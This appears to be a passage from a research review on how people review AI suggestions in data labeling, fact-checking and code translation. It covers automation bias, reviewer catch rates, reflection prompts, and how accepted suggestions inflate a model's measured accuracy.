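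A more visible warning worked better in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), where 120 participants corrected boxes around objects in driving images. In one condition, each box's border was colored on a scale from blue to red to show how uncertain the model was about the box's position. Without the colors, participants mostly adjusted boxes that were already accurate and left the uncertain ones alone. They edited more of the uncertain boxes when the colors were shown.

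The average overlap with the correct boxes rose from 88.3% to 89.0%, and the time per image fell from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds. Both gains were small, and the time saving was only borderline significant. People may have ignored Levy and colleagues' flags because they appeared in a side panel when someone opened a label, whereas the colors were visible on the image itself. Neither kind of warning can point to a term or object that the model has not marked.

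Having people search before they see any marks can reduce omissions. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to find tumors in mammograms with the help of software marks. In the first experiment, a tumor appeared in 100 of every 1,000 images. The software marked 60 of these tumors and put 245 marks in the wrong place, so only about 20% of its marks were right. When participants could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them on 34% of trials. In a second experiment, people missed fewer tumors when the marks always appeared after a first search than when they appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms.

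People may search less carefully if they expect marks. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected marks looked at less of the image on their first search than people who expected none. Levy and colleagues suggest having one annotator work without pre-annotations and another then use them to add missing terms. *WhoSaidIt* reports that model labels shown after a first judgment caught examples that annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence about food that "doesn't look vegetarian". Both arrangements improve coverage but give up most of the time that suggestions could have saved.

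## Which wrong suggestions reviewers catch

Reviewers catch some kinds of wrong suggestion far more often than others. Beck and colleagues measured this by asking 2,784 online workers in the US to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from ten tables in company reports. The tables listed greenhouse gas emissions by year and scope. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 the rest of its value chain. Each screen showed a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants marked it as correct or incorrect. Beck and colleagues wrote the claims themselves and modeled the errors on ones that language models had made with similar tables.

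Only the last seven tables counted towards the score, and four of them came with a wrong figure.

| The AI's figure | What the reviewer has to do | Share who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Has a wrong digit | Compare it with the table | 82% |
| Belongs to another year or scope | Check the row and column | About 77% |
| Breaks the rules for what counts | Understand the rules | 31% |
| Is right, but for a technical reason | Know two ways of counting emissions from electricity | 21% |

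A reviewer can find a wrong digit or a misplaced value by comparing the claim with the table. This comparison doesn't reveal a figure that breaks the rules, because the figure is in the table where the reviewer expects it. The rules appeared on every screen and excluded, for example, percentages and figures that covered only part of the company, but most reviewers did not apply them. The scored tables contained so few errors that the catch rates are more useful as a ranking than as precise estimates.

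People judged about two thirds of the claims correctly. Accepting every claim would have scored 43%, and rejecting every claim 57%. The score isn't a recovery rate, because it doesn't measure whether people found the right figure.

Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so we can't tell whether the suggestions helped. People reading the tables without suggestions might have made the same mistake about the rules, or might have read the rules more carefully because they had no figure to start from. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they would have liked an unaided group.

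### Effort, first impressions and a bonus

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first three claims were either all right or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

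Three wrong claims at the start made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. The bonus had no clear effect either. It may have been too small or too hard to earn, or people may already have been doing their best on a task that was too hard for them.

Having to enter the right figure made people reject fewer claims, both wrong and right. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but the difference was not significant once Beck and colleagues controlled for people's demographics, attitudes and time spent. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports an earlier version of the study with a full regression table. There, among people who had no bonus and started with three right claims, the requirement lowered the odds of a needless correction by 21%. It raised the odds of missing an error by 11%, but this could easily be chance.

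The abstract gives a gloomier impression because it reports that the requirement "increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions" but omits the drop in needless corrections, which kept accuracy from falling. The abstract of the version that Beck and colleagues published in April 2026 also omits this drop. If missed errors are a project's main concern, there is still reason to avoid making it more work to reject a suggestion than to accept it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of annotators flag errors and another correct them, but they didn't test this.

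### Who misses errors

A week before the task, 1,230 participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favorable views missed more errors. In the thesis, people above the median in favorability had 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong claim than people below it, which would raise a miss rate of 30% to about 37%. The skeptics rejected more correct claims but were more accurate overall. People who hadn't taken the survey behaved much like those who favored AI.

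In the thesis's regression table, some demographic groups differed from each other by more than skeptics and enthusiasts did. The table therefore doesn't support Beck and colleagues' claim that attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. Speed was also a stronger predictor than attitudes. The fastest quarter of participants had 1.7 to 1.9 times the odds of missing an error compared with the other three quarters, which hardly differed from one another. A project could therefore benefit from looking at its fastest reviewers, but slowing everyone else down might not help. These are correlations, and people who rush may differ in other ways.

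Experience with the task can also help people reject wrong suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring, some with AI suggestions and some without. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers and 76% of the online workers' answers were wrong. Without suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly, and both made fewer mistakes on the same questions. The tutors' advantage therefore seems to have been in resisting wrong suggestions. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on how often people followed them.

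### Asking for reasons

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) added work to both accepting and rejecting a suggestion, whereas Beck and colleagues added it only to rejecting. University students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, then received eight suggestions for improving it from the language model GPT-4.1. Four were sound, and the researchers had the model make the other four flawed: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted the possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the rest also had to write a brief reason each time.

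Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who didn't. They also accepted more of the sound ones, 86% compared with 81%, so their caution did not lead them to reject more good advice.

Writing reasons took students longer. Among those who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without, or about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how many suggestions are flawed. With half of them flawed, as here, writing reasons would prevent one bad acceptance for about every three minutes of extra work. If only one in ten were flawed and the effect stayed the same, preventing one would take about 15 minutes.

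Many of the students' reasons had little substance. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding", and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed one. Students who rejected the misinterpreted results usually identified the mistake, but reasons for rejecting the irrelevant data and the unsuitable structure were often less specific. Requiring a reason may have worked partly by making students pause, or by making acceptance less convenient.

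Having to decide on each suggestion separately did not, by itself, seem to make students less likely to accept them all. Among students who made separate decisions without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of those who could accept everything with a single choice. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted all eight, but the difference from the 31% group fell just short of statistical significance.

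### Thinking before seeing the answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people think before they used an AI's answer. Participants either answered first and could then revise, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and some also saw how confident the AI was. A final group had no AI. The analysis covers 199 people who were asked to replace the starchiest ingredient in a meal. The simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

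The table shows how often people found that ingredient. The figures for questions where the AI was right are calculated from the other two columns.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Made to think first | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Thinking first more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people who never saw its answer. It seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. If these effects were the same at other levels of AI accuracy, thinking first would raise overall accuracy only when more than about a fifth of the suggestions were wrong.

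The three methods did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer a full first answer to a delay, which takes less effort. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference either, much as reviewers of medical notes had ignored confidence flags. Participants considered the systems that made them think to be more complex. When the complete answer had to be correct, including the replacement, the methods significantly helped with wrong suggestions only among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking. Their accuracy on those questions rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% for everyone else.

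The content of a reflection prompt may also affect how well people catch errors, but the evidence is slight. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts for reflection on AI-written plans and drafts. People were more accurate at judging whether the output contained errors with a prompt called "Assumptions" than with one called "WhatIf", but the effect was small. The other differences in how often people missed errors were not significant.

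### Withholding doubtful suggestions

Another option is selective prediction, in which the model answers when it is confident and sends the remaining items to people. The project then has to decide what to tell those people. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this choice with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Their 198 participants judged whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The model would have passed all of these photographs on to a person, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right for exactly half.

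For each photograph, participants were told that the AI had passed it on, shown the AI's guess, given both, or given neither. They were most accurate (61.9%) when told only that the AI had passed the photograph on, compared with 58.4% when given neither. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people expect a hard image and concentrate more. They didn't measure how long people took, so the improvement may have come from working more slowly.

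Compared with giving no information, showing only the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the guess was wrong. When the guess was right, people already tended to give the same answer without seeing it, which left less room for improvement. If the gain and loss stayed the same, the AI would have to be right on more than about 63% of the photographs it passed on for its guesses to improve accuracy overall. A model's least confident answers may well fall short of that, even if the model is very accurate overall.

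Withholding suggestions also gives up the 5.1 points on photographs that the AI would have got right. The method also depends on the model's confidence. If the model is confidently wrong, the item never reaches a person, so no change to the review screen can help.

### Evidence in place of a verdict

An AI model can show people the evidence it found without showing its answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 AI-written sentences that people checked for factual accuracy. The AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

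On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Sending only those sentences to people raised total accuracy to 89.3% and spared them the other 85% of the work. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

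They then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the checker's output. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with the search results and selected quotations. None of the other eight displays made raters significantly more accurate than they were without help.

With the quotations, raters' accuracy rose from about 71% to 79% on sentences where the checker's hidden verdict was right. It did not fall where the verdict was wrong (64%, compared with about 62% without help). Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy by about seven more points, to 86%, where the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it where the verdict was wrong, so the two effects largely canceled out. Raters who saw two opposing arguments did no better than raters without help, possibly because they had too much to read.

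More explanation can also slow people down without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), adding explanations to an AI prediction changed how much people relied on the prediction but not how accurate their decisions were. The most persuasive explanations made people much slower.

In a further round, Jain and colleagues combined several evidence-assisted ratings for each sentence. Sending the doubtful sentences to these raters brought total accuracy to 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unaided raters. But the round was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the difference. Later, when the pool of raters had become more skilled, the evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A display that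 helps new annotators may therefore need testing again after a few weeks.

### Planting known errors

A project can also mix deliberately wrong suggestions into the work to see whether reviewers catch them. Beck and colleagues propose spreading such checks through a task and adapting the task to the results, but they did not test the idea. Their experiment gives one reason to doubt it, since half of the participants began with three wrong claims and this didn't make them more watchful. But they got no feedback, so anyone who missed the errors had no reason to change. Telling people what they missed might work better.

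A project with no gold standard can use planted errors to measure undercorrection, even if planting them doesn't improve anyone's work. If a reviewer misses a third of errors, the project would need about 85 planted errors to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. At one planted error per 20 items, each reviewer would have to check 1,700 items, though the project could pool several reviewers to get an average sooner.

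The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones. A changed digit is the easiest error to plant, and Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of those. A project that tested only with changed digits could conclude that its reviewers miss fewer than one error in five, while they accept more than two thirds of the figures that break the project's rules.

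## How often label suggestions are accepted, and how they shift the labels

Three labeling experiments report both how accurate the model was and how often people accepted its suggestions. In Schulz, Meyer and colleagues' *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), experts marked the steps of reasoning in texts about medical and teaching cases. In Beck, Lee and colleagues' *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students classified tweets about measures against the virus. This is not the Beck who ran the emissions experiment. In Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues' *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), online workers sorted inquiries to a phone company under 21 labels.

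| Task | Model's score | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about patients | F1 of 0.63 | 56% |
| Reasoning about pupils | F1 of 0.55 | 54% |
| Covid-19 tweets, fixed model | 68% accuracy | 73% in round one, 72% in round two |
| Covid-19 tweets, retrained model | 68% accuracy at the start | 68% in round one, 69% in round two |
| Phone inquiries, weak model | 44% accuracy | 45% |
| Phone inquiries, strong model | 59% accuracy | 64% |

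In every row, people accepted suggestions about as often as the model was right, though this doesn't show that they kept the right ones.

### A weak model that helped as much as a strong one

Only one of the three experiments, the one with phone inquiries, separates right suggestions from wrong ones. Its 54 participants labeled 79 inquiries, such as one about calls that drop on the drive to work, which belongs under "Network Complaints". Participants with assistance saw the five most likely labels, with bars showing the model's confidence, and could open the full list. The suggestions came from either a weak model, trained on 21 labeled examples, or a strong one, trained on 221. The five labels included the right one 86% of the time with the weak model and 94% with the strong one.

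| | No suggestions | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top suggestion right | – | 44% | 59% |
| People's accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| People chose the top suggestion when it was wrong | – | 11% | 26% |
| Average time per inquiry | 9.4 seconds | 8.8 seconds | 9.1 seconds |

Suggestions from a weak model, whose first choice was wrong more than half the time, raised people's accuracy by seven percentage points. Suggestions from a stronger model did not raise it by more, and the gain fell just short of statistical significance. The figures imply that people kept nearly 90% of the correct top suggestions from either model. But they found the right label for about 72% of the inquiries the weak model got wrong, and for only about 60% of those the strong model got wrong. This lower recovery rate offset the benefit of the strong model's better suggestions.

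The inquiries that the strong model got wrong were probably harder for people too, which would explain some of this. Desmond and colleagues also suggest that people may have learned to distrust the weak model because it often assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

The time savings were small because the full list was slow to use. People took about 7 seconds when they chose from the five suggested labels, but when they opened the full list, they took 15 seconds with the weak model and 18 with the strong one. The full list was sorted by the model's confidence, whereas people without assistance had an alphabetical one. At these speeds, people using the strong model had to find their answer among the five labels about 81% of the time to be as fast as people without assistance, and they did so 83% of the time. Sorting the full list alphabetically might have saved more time than improving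 the model.

### Experts with suggestions that were often wrong

Schulz and colleagues studied a task that is hard for both people and models. University students had written short texts explaining how they diagnosed a fictional patient or worked out why a fictional pupil misbehaved. Experts marked passages of any length in these texts and labeled each as generating a hypothesis, generating evidence, evaluating evidence or drawing a conclusion. Three of the five medical experts and two of the four teaching experts received suggestions, and the others received none. The suggestions appeared in gray, and the experts were told to accept only those that matched what they would have marked anyway.

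Many of the rejected suggestions were wrong only about where the stretch started or ended. These could still point annotators to the right passage and label, so the acceptance rates of 56% and 54% may understate how useful the suggestions were.

All the experts had done the same task before without suggestions. Compared with that earlier work, the medical experts who received suggestions became 35% faster, and those who didn't became 21% faster. In teaching, the gains were 20% with suggestions and 11% without. But each group had only two or three people. One of the two medical experts without suggestions became 36% faster, a larger gain than that of two of the three medical experts with suggestions. The other became slower.

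Suggestions also seemed to make the teaching experts more consistent. Their agreement averaged 0.75 with suggestions and 0.69 without, on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. In medicine, agreement differed little. Schulz and colleagues considered the bias from suggestions negligible, mainly because agreement between an expert with suggestions and one without was about as high as agreement between two experts without suggestions.

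The experts with suggestions did agree more with the model's predictions than the other experts did, though, by about 0.1 (0.52 against 0.42 in the first teaching phase, for example). A shift of this size may not matter much for training data, but scoring the model against the assisted labels would inflate its score by about 0.1. The medical experts also stayed slightly closer to the model's predictions after the suggestions stopped, so they may have picked up its way of labeling.

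Schulz and colleagues then gave each expert a model trained only on that expert's own earlier labels, hoping the experts would accept more suggestions. They accepted fewer, probably because these models had less training data and made more errors. Agreement among the medical experts who received suggestions fell to 0.43, then rose to 0.68 when they worked without suggestions. Schulz and colleagues think the different models biased the experts toward different labels. But agreement in the control group also fell sharply during the phase with individual models, mostly because of one annotator, so the texts may partly explain the drop.

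### What a steady acceptance rate means

In the Covid-19 experiment, 21 students decided whether a tweet mentioned measures against the virus and, if so, whether it supported them, opposed them or only commented. Seven students labeled without suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labeled. The last seven started with the same model, but in the second round it was retrained on the student's own labels after every ten tweets.

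Students accepted the model's suggestions, including the wrong ones, at nearly the same rates in both rounds of 100 tweets. Beck, Lee and colleagues had reasoned that these rates would rise if students came to trust the model. Students also corrected many suggestions, for example when the model classified a tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit as a comment on government measures. The researchers concluded that the students had remained critical.

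A steady acceptance rate is evidence against growing trust, but the students could have trusted the model too much from the start. Two hundred tweets are also too few to show what happens after weeks of work. The rates exclude one student who accepted almost everything in under a second per tweet, while all the others took at least seven seconds. Removing those labels made sense for the dataset, but a study of how annotators treat suggestions needs to count such people.

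The gains in quality look large. Each round included 30 tweets with expert labels as a check on accuracy. Students got 71% of these right without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model and 83% with the retrained one. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.48 without suggestions, 0.78 with the fixed model and 0.65 with the retrained one.

But the check tweets came from the same 200 used to train the model, and its suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of them for the second group and 94% for the third. Students would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. So the 20-point gain came from nearly perfect suggestions. The model was right about 68% of the time on new tweets, but those had no expert labels, so there was no way to check whether its suggestions helped.

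Because of the check tweets, students could also have accepted 73% of suggestions from a 68% accurate model without accepting any errors. If the model was right on 97% of the check tweets and 68% of the others, about 77% of all its suggestions were right, which is more than the 73% students accepted.

### When several answers are reasonable

The largest of these experiments used a more subjective task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara preregistered their hypotheses and collected about 7,000 annotations from 350 online annotators.

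The annotators labeled 400 quotes from recorded community conversations. Half came from New York, where people talked about Covid-19 vaccines and local support, and half came from Boston before its 2021 mayoral election. Five people labeled each quote, choosing every label that applied. The New York list had 20 labels describing people's motives for health decisions, such as "Getting back to normal" and "Basing decisions on data".

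Schroeder and colleagues tested four versions of the labeling task on the New York quotes. The control group saw only the quote and the list of labels. A second group also saw a line of tags suggested by GPT-4, and a third saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. The fourth group saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues then repeated the second version with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with the Boston quotes.

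The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes people also chose.

| People who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Without suggestions, fewer than half of GPT-4's labels matched those chosen by a majority of annotators. After the annotators saw GPT-4's labels, that share rose to more than four fifths. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4 among the five annotators was most common (38%) when its labels were already highlighted. Llama's suggestions had a somewhat weaker effect, with majorities choosing 65% of its labels.

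The shift could change what a researcher concludes from the data. "Basing decisions on data" was among the rarest motives in the unaided labels, applied to 4 of 200 quotes. When people saw GPT-4's tags as a line of text, they used that label 19 times, and it tied for second most common motive.

People did not get faster with suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per New York quote without them, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time. These groups felt more confident and believed they understood the task and the community better, but they failed about as many of the simple comprehension checks as the control group, so their greater confidence is not evidence of better labels.

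### Where language models do save time

Other recent experiments with language models found clear time savings. In *AnnoABSA*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had eight experienced annotators label opinions in restaurant reviews, with and without suggestions from Gemma-3-27B. For "The pizza was delicious", annotators marked the thing under review and the words that express the opinion, then chose a category and said whether the opinion was positive. Suggestions reduced the average time per example by 30%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds.

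Entering four pieces of information for every opinion takes many clicks, whereas Schroeder and colleagues' annotators only had to tick boxes after judging a quote.

Hellwig and colleagues left the effect of suggestions on label quality to future research. This question matters more with their tool because it shows the model the ten most similar examples that people have already labeled. These examples improve the suggestions if their labels are right, but a mistake that an annotator accepts early on can become an example for later suggestions.

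*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a much smaller test, with two annotators and 40 texts. They first checked a language model's labels for sentiments and emotions, and agreed with each other and with the model 70–80% of the time. When they later worked without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The annotators therefore checked the model's labels on the next 160 texts. Forty texts are too few to rule out that seeing the model's labels influenced the annotators' own, especially since they had no definitions to follow.

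### How a model gains from labels it suggested

If people accept some suggestions that they wouldn't have chosen themselves, their labels are no longer an independent test of the model. Suppose a model labels 100 posts, and people who haven't seen its labels would give the same label on 60 of them. Scored against those people's labels, the model is 60% accurate. If people instead review the model's labels, and accept those 60 and some of the other 40, the model's measured accuracy rises even though its labels haven't changed.

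1. On the 60 posts where they would have chosen the same label anyway, they keep it.
2. On the other 40, they would have chosen something else. The suggestion seems plausible enough on 20 of these that they keep it, and they correct the other 20.
3. The reviewed labels become the gold standard. They match the model's labels on 60 + 20 = 80 posts.

The model's score has risen from 60% to 80%, although its output is exactly the same. If a model matches a share *s* of independent labels, and reviewers keep its label in a share *k* of the other cases, its score will be

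*s* + (1 − *s*)*k*.

Some of the increase may come from suggestions that corrected people's mistakes. If people working alone would have mislabeled 5 of those 20 posts and the model labeled them correctly, the model's true accuracy is 65%, and the reviewed labels overstate it by 15 points instead of 20.

A second model would also get a misleading score. Suppose it also matches 60 of the independent labels. On the 20 posts where reviewers kept the first model's label, it matches the independent label 12 times and the first model's label 4 times. Its score against the reviewed labels is 60 − 12 + 4, or 52%, which is 28 points below the first model's score even though the two models are equally good. But if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and on those 20 posts matches the independent label 3 times and the first model's label 15 times, its score rises to 72%.

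Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation directly. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the unaided labels, but each scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's labels were closer to GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) than either model's were to people's unaided labels, so labels shifted towards one model would probably raise the other's score as well.

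### The same effect with trained annotators

The inflation also occurred with much older software and with well-trained annotators, who may be harder to influence than online workers. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested two parsers, programs that work out which words in a sentence depend on which others, and how. The annotators were five MIT students, most of them linguistics majors, who had trained for two months and then annotated sentences for five more months.

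For each of 360 sentences, one student annotated from scratch and a second checked the result. Two others each corrected the output of one parser. The reviewers didn't know whether an analysis came from a person or a program, and they had to approve or correct every word. The table shows the share of words each parser got right when scored against each set of labels.

| Reference labels | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
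|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis, checked by another | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well on the human labels, but each scored three to four points higher than the other on labels made by correcting its own output. Each also scored higher on labels made by correcting the other's output than on the human labels, as in the example of two models that share mistakes.

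Berzak and colleagues then checked how much of the gain was deserved. Where the labels differed, a student who hadn't worked on the sentence ranked them without knowing their source. These judges preferred the human label 57–64% of the time. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, the judges preferred the human label 74–85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed it, the preference was close to even (52–58%). The reviewers had therefore approved errors specific to one parser, but many of the labels that both parsers proposed were about as good as the human ones.

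### Removed noise or lost disagreement?

Suggestions made annotators agree more in most of these experiments. This is useful if they had disagreed through carelessness or because they chose different arbitrary cutoffs, but harmful if they had disagreed because the item can reasonably be read in more than one way, especially in a dataset meant to capture a range of views.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) reports a pilot experiment with surveillance-style videos. Eighteen volunteers marked when each event began and ended, what it was, and whether it was normal or abnormal. Each person labeled five videos with a model's suggestions and five without. Suggestions reduced the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, a 23% reduction (95% confidence interval 12% to 33%).

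| | With suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators (1 = identical, 0 = chance) | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Agreement with the consensus of all six annotators | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Spread of start times | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Spread of end times | 1.21 | 2.10 |
| Variety of event labels (entropy) | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Variety of normal/abnormal labels (entropy) | 0.60 | 0.64 |

A favorable interpretation is that the suggestions mostly removed noise, since annotators placed event boundaries more consistently while the variety of their labels hardly changed. They also left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, moving the boundaries of 65% and relabeling 50%.

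This reading may be wrong, because the consensus for each video came from six people and half of all the annotations were assisted. If suggestions pulled the assisted annotators towards the model, they also pulled the consensus that way, so the two groups could look equally close to it. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of their paper that similar closeness doesn't show that the model had no influence. A better test would compare both groups with a consensus of unaided annotators, leaving out the person being scored.

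Suggestions could also change the majority label without changing the entropy. If two of three people call an event a fight and the third calls it a robbery, the entropy is the same as if two had called it a robbery and one a fight. People edited most segments but deleted none, so they may have adjusted the model's division of the video without considering how they would have divided it themselves. The acceptance rate could be 24% or 100%, depending on whether edited segments count as accepted.

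In some tasks, much of the disagreement between annotators is noise. Schulz and colleagues mixed 50 texts that the experts had already annotated into a later batch, without telling them. The experts' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.77 in medicine and 0.71 in teaching. Agreement between different experts without suggestions was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, so a good part of their disagreement came from experts being inconsistent with themselves. Suggestions that reduce this inconsistency don't hide anyone's considered opinion.

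The community conversations are harder to interpret. Twenty labels are a lot to keep in mind, and an unaided annotator may forget that "Basing decisions on data" is one of them. Some of the 15 extra quotes with this label may be ones that people had overlooked. But deciding whether a speaker relied on data also takes interpretation, and GPT-4 may have used a broader definition than most readers would. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each explanation contributed. Blind judging of the changed labels, as with the parsers, could help, provided the judges don't just replace one interpretation with another.

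A project can avoid much of this uncertainty if it keeps some labels that suggestions haven't influenced. *WhoSaidIt* does this for every item, since its annotators commit to their own labels before they see the model's. It takes less work to have people label only a random sample without suggestions, and to score the model on that sample alone. A sample of 400 posts is enough to estimate an accuracy of about 60% to within five percentage points. If other annotators label the same posts with suggestions, the project can also see which labels become more common, and by how much.

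## Writing and coding from flawed drafts

In Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled data, AI seemed to help people more with creating content than with making decisions. But finding and fixing the faults in a draft can take people longer than writing their own version.

### Translating code in 30 minutes

In *Better Together?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) asked 32 software engineers at IBM to translate two small programs from Java to Python. One was a trie, which stores words by their shared beginnings, and the other was a priority queue, which releases items in order of priority. Each engineer translated one program alone and the other with drafts from TransCoder, a model that translates between programming languages. The researchers randomly varied which came first, whether engineers got one draft or five, and whether the drafts were better or worse.

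Weisz and colleagues gave the engineers 30 minutes for each program, which was deliberately too short to finish. The drafts covered the whole program, but only 11% to 67% of a draft's methods (the separate functions that make up a program) passed their tests. Weisz and colleagues also counted errors per line of code, including faulty statements, leftover Java, and missing code or documentation.

| | Errors per line | Methods that worked |
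|---|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 0.63 | 31% |
| Engineers with drafts | 0.31 | 51% |
| Worse drafts, unedited | 0.47 | 43% |
| Engineers with worse drafts | 0.40 | 47% |
| Better drafts, unedited | 0.27 | 52% |
| Engineers with better drafts | 0.22 | 54% |

(The paper also gives 34% of methods for engineers alone, but the 62% increase it reports fits the lower figure.)

Engineers with drafts made half as many errors per line, but most of that gain came from the drafts themselves. An engineer who handed in one of the worse drafts unread would have averaged 0.47 errors per line, compared with 0.63 for engineers without drafts. A poor draft can be better than unaided work because it includes an attempt at every method, while someone who starts with an empty file runs out of time.

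The size of the benefit therefore depends on the deadline. Given a whole day, most of the engineers could probably have finished either program alone, and the experiment can't show whether a draft would have saved them time. It also can't show a break-even accuracy for errors per line, since even the worst draft, with 0.60 errors per line, was slightly better than the average engineer working alone.

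Weisz and colleagues compared each engineer's code with the drafts that engineer had received. Seventeen of the 32 engineers wrote code with fewer errors per line than their best draft, by an average of 0.11. Nine wrote code with more errors per line than their worst draft, by an average of 0.04, and the other six fell within the range of their drafts. The overall improvement in errors per line was small but statistically significant. The share of methods that worked did not improve overall.

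Engineers who had used Python in the past month had about 15 times the odds of improving their drafts, compared with those who had used it in the past year but not the past month. Because the sample was small, the true ratio could be much lower. Of the engineers who made their drafts worse, one deleted the documentation despite instructions to include it, and many others didn't run their code, though running it would have revealed many of the errors.

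### Fewer gaps, more faulty logic

The total number of errors fell by only about a fifth, from 946 to 763, but errors per line fell by half, which implies that engineers with drafts ended up with more code. The drafts also changed the kinds of errors in the code. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Weisz and colleagues report.

| Kind of error | Without drafts | With drafts |
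|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic, such as a wrong condition or loop | 112 | 281 |
| Java features left in the Python | 331 | 181 |
| Missing code | 96 | 17 |
| Missing documentation | 179 | 54 |
| Code with no counterpart in the original | 24 | 64 |
| Method that fails its tests | 204 | 166 |

Engineers working without drafts left more gaps and untranslated Java in their code. With drafts, they left more than twice as many logic errors, most of which probably came from the drafts. Logic errors are harder to spot than a missing method. One participant noticed that the model had changed "size - 1" to "size" and warned that someone skimming the code could easily miss it.

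The drafts changed the task from writing to reviewing, but engineers rated its mental demand, effort and frustration about the same with drafts as without. Most still thought the drafts had made their work easier and faster.

Giving engineers five drafts instead of one had no effect on errors per line or on the share of methods that worked, but those with five reported more mental demand (14.1 against 10.4 on a 20-point scale) and more frustration (9.1 against 4.9). Nine of the 16 engineers with five drafts said they had too many, while only three of the 16 with one draft wanted more. Some copied methods from several drafts and lost code or documentation in the process. A person can compare a shortlist of labels at a glance, but comparing five versions of a program means reading several hundred lines of similar code.

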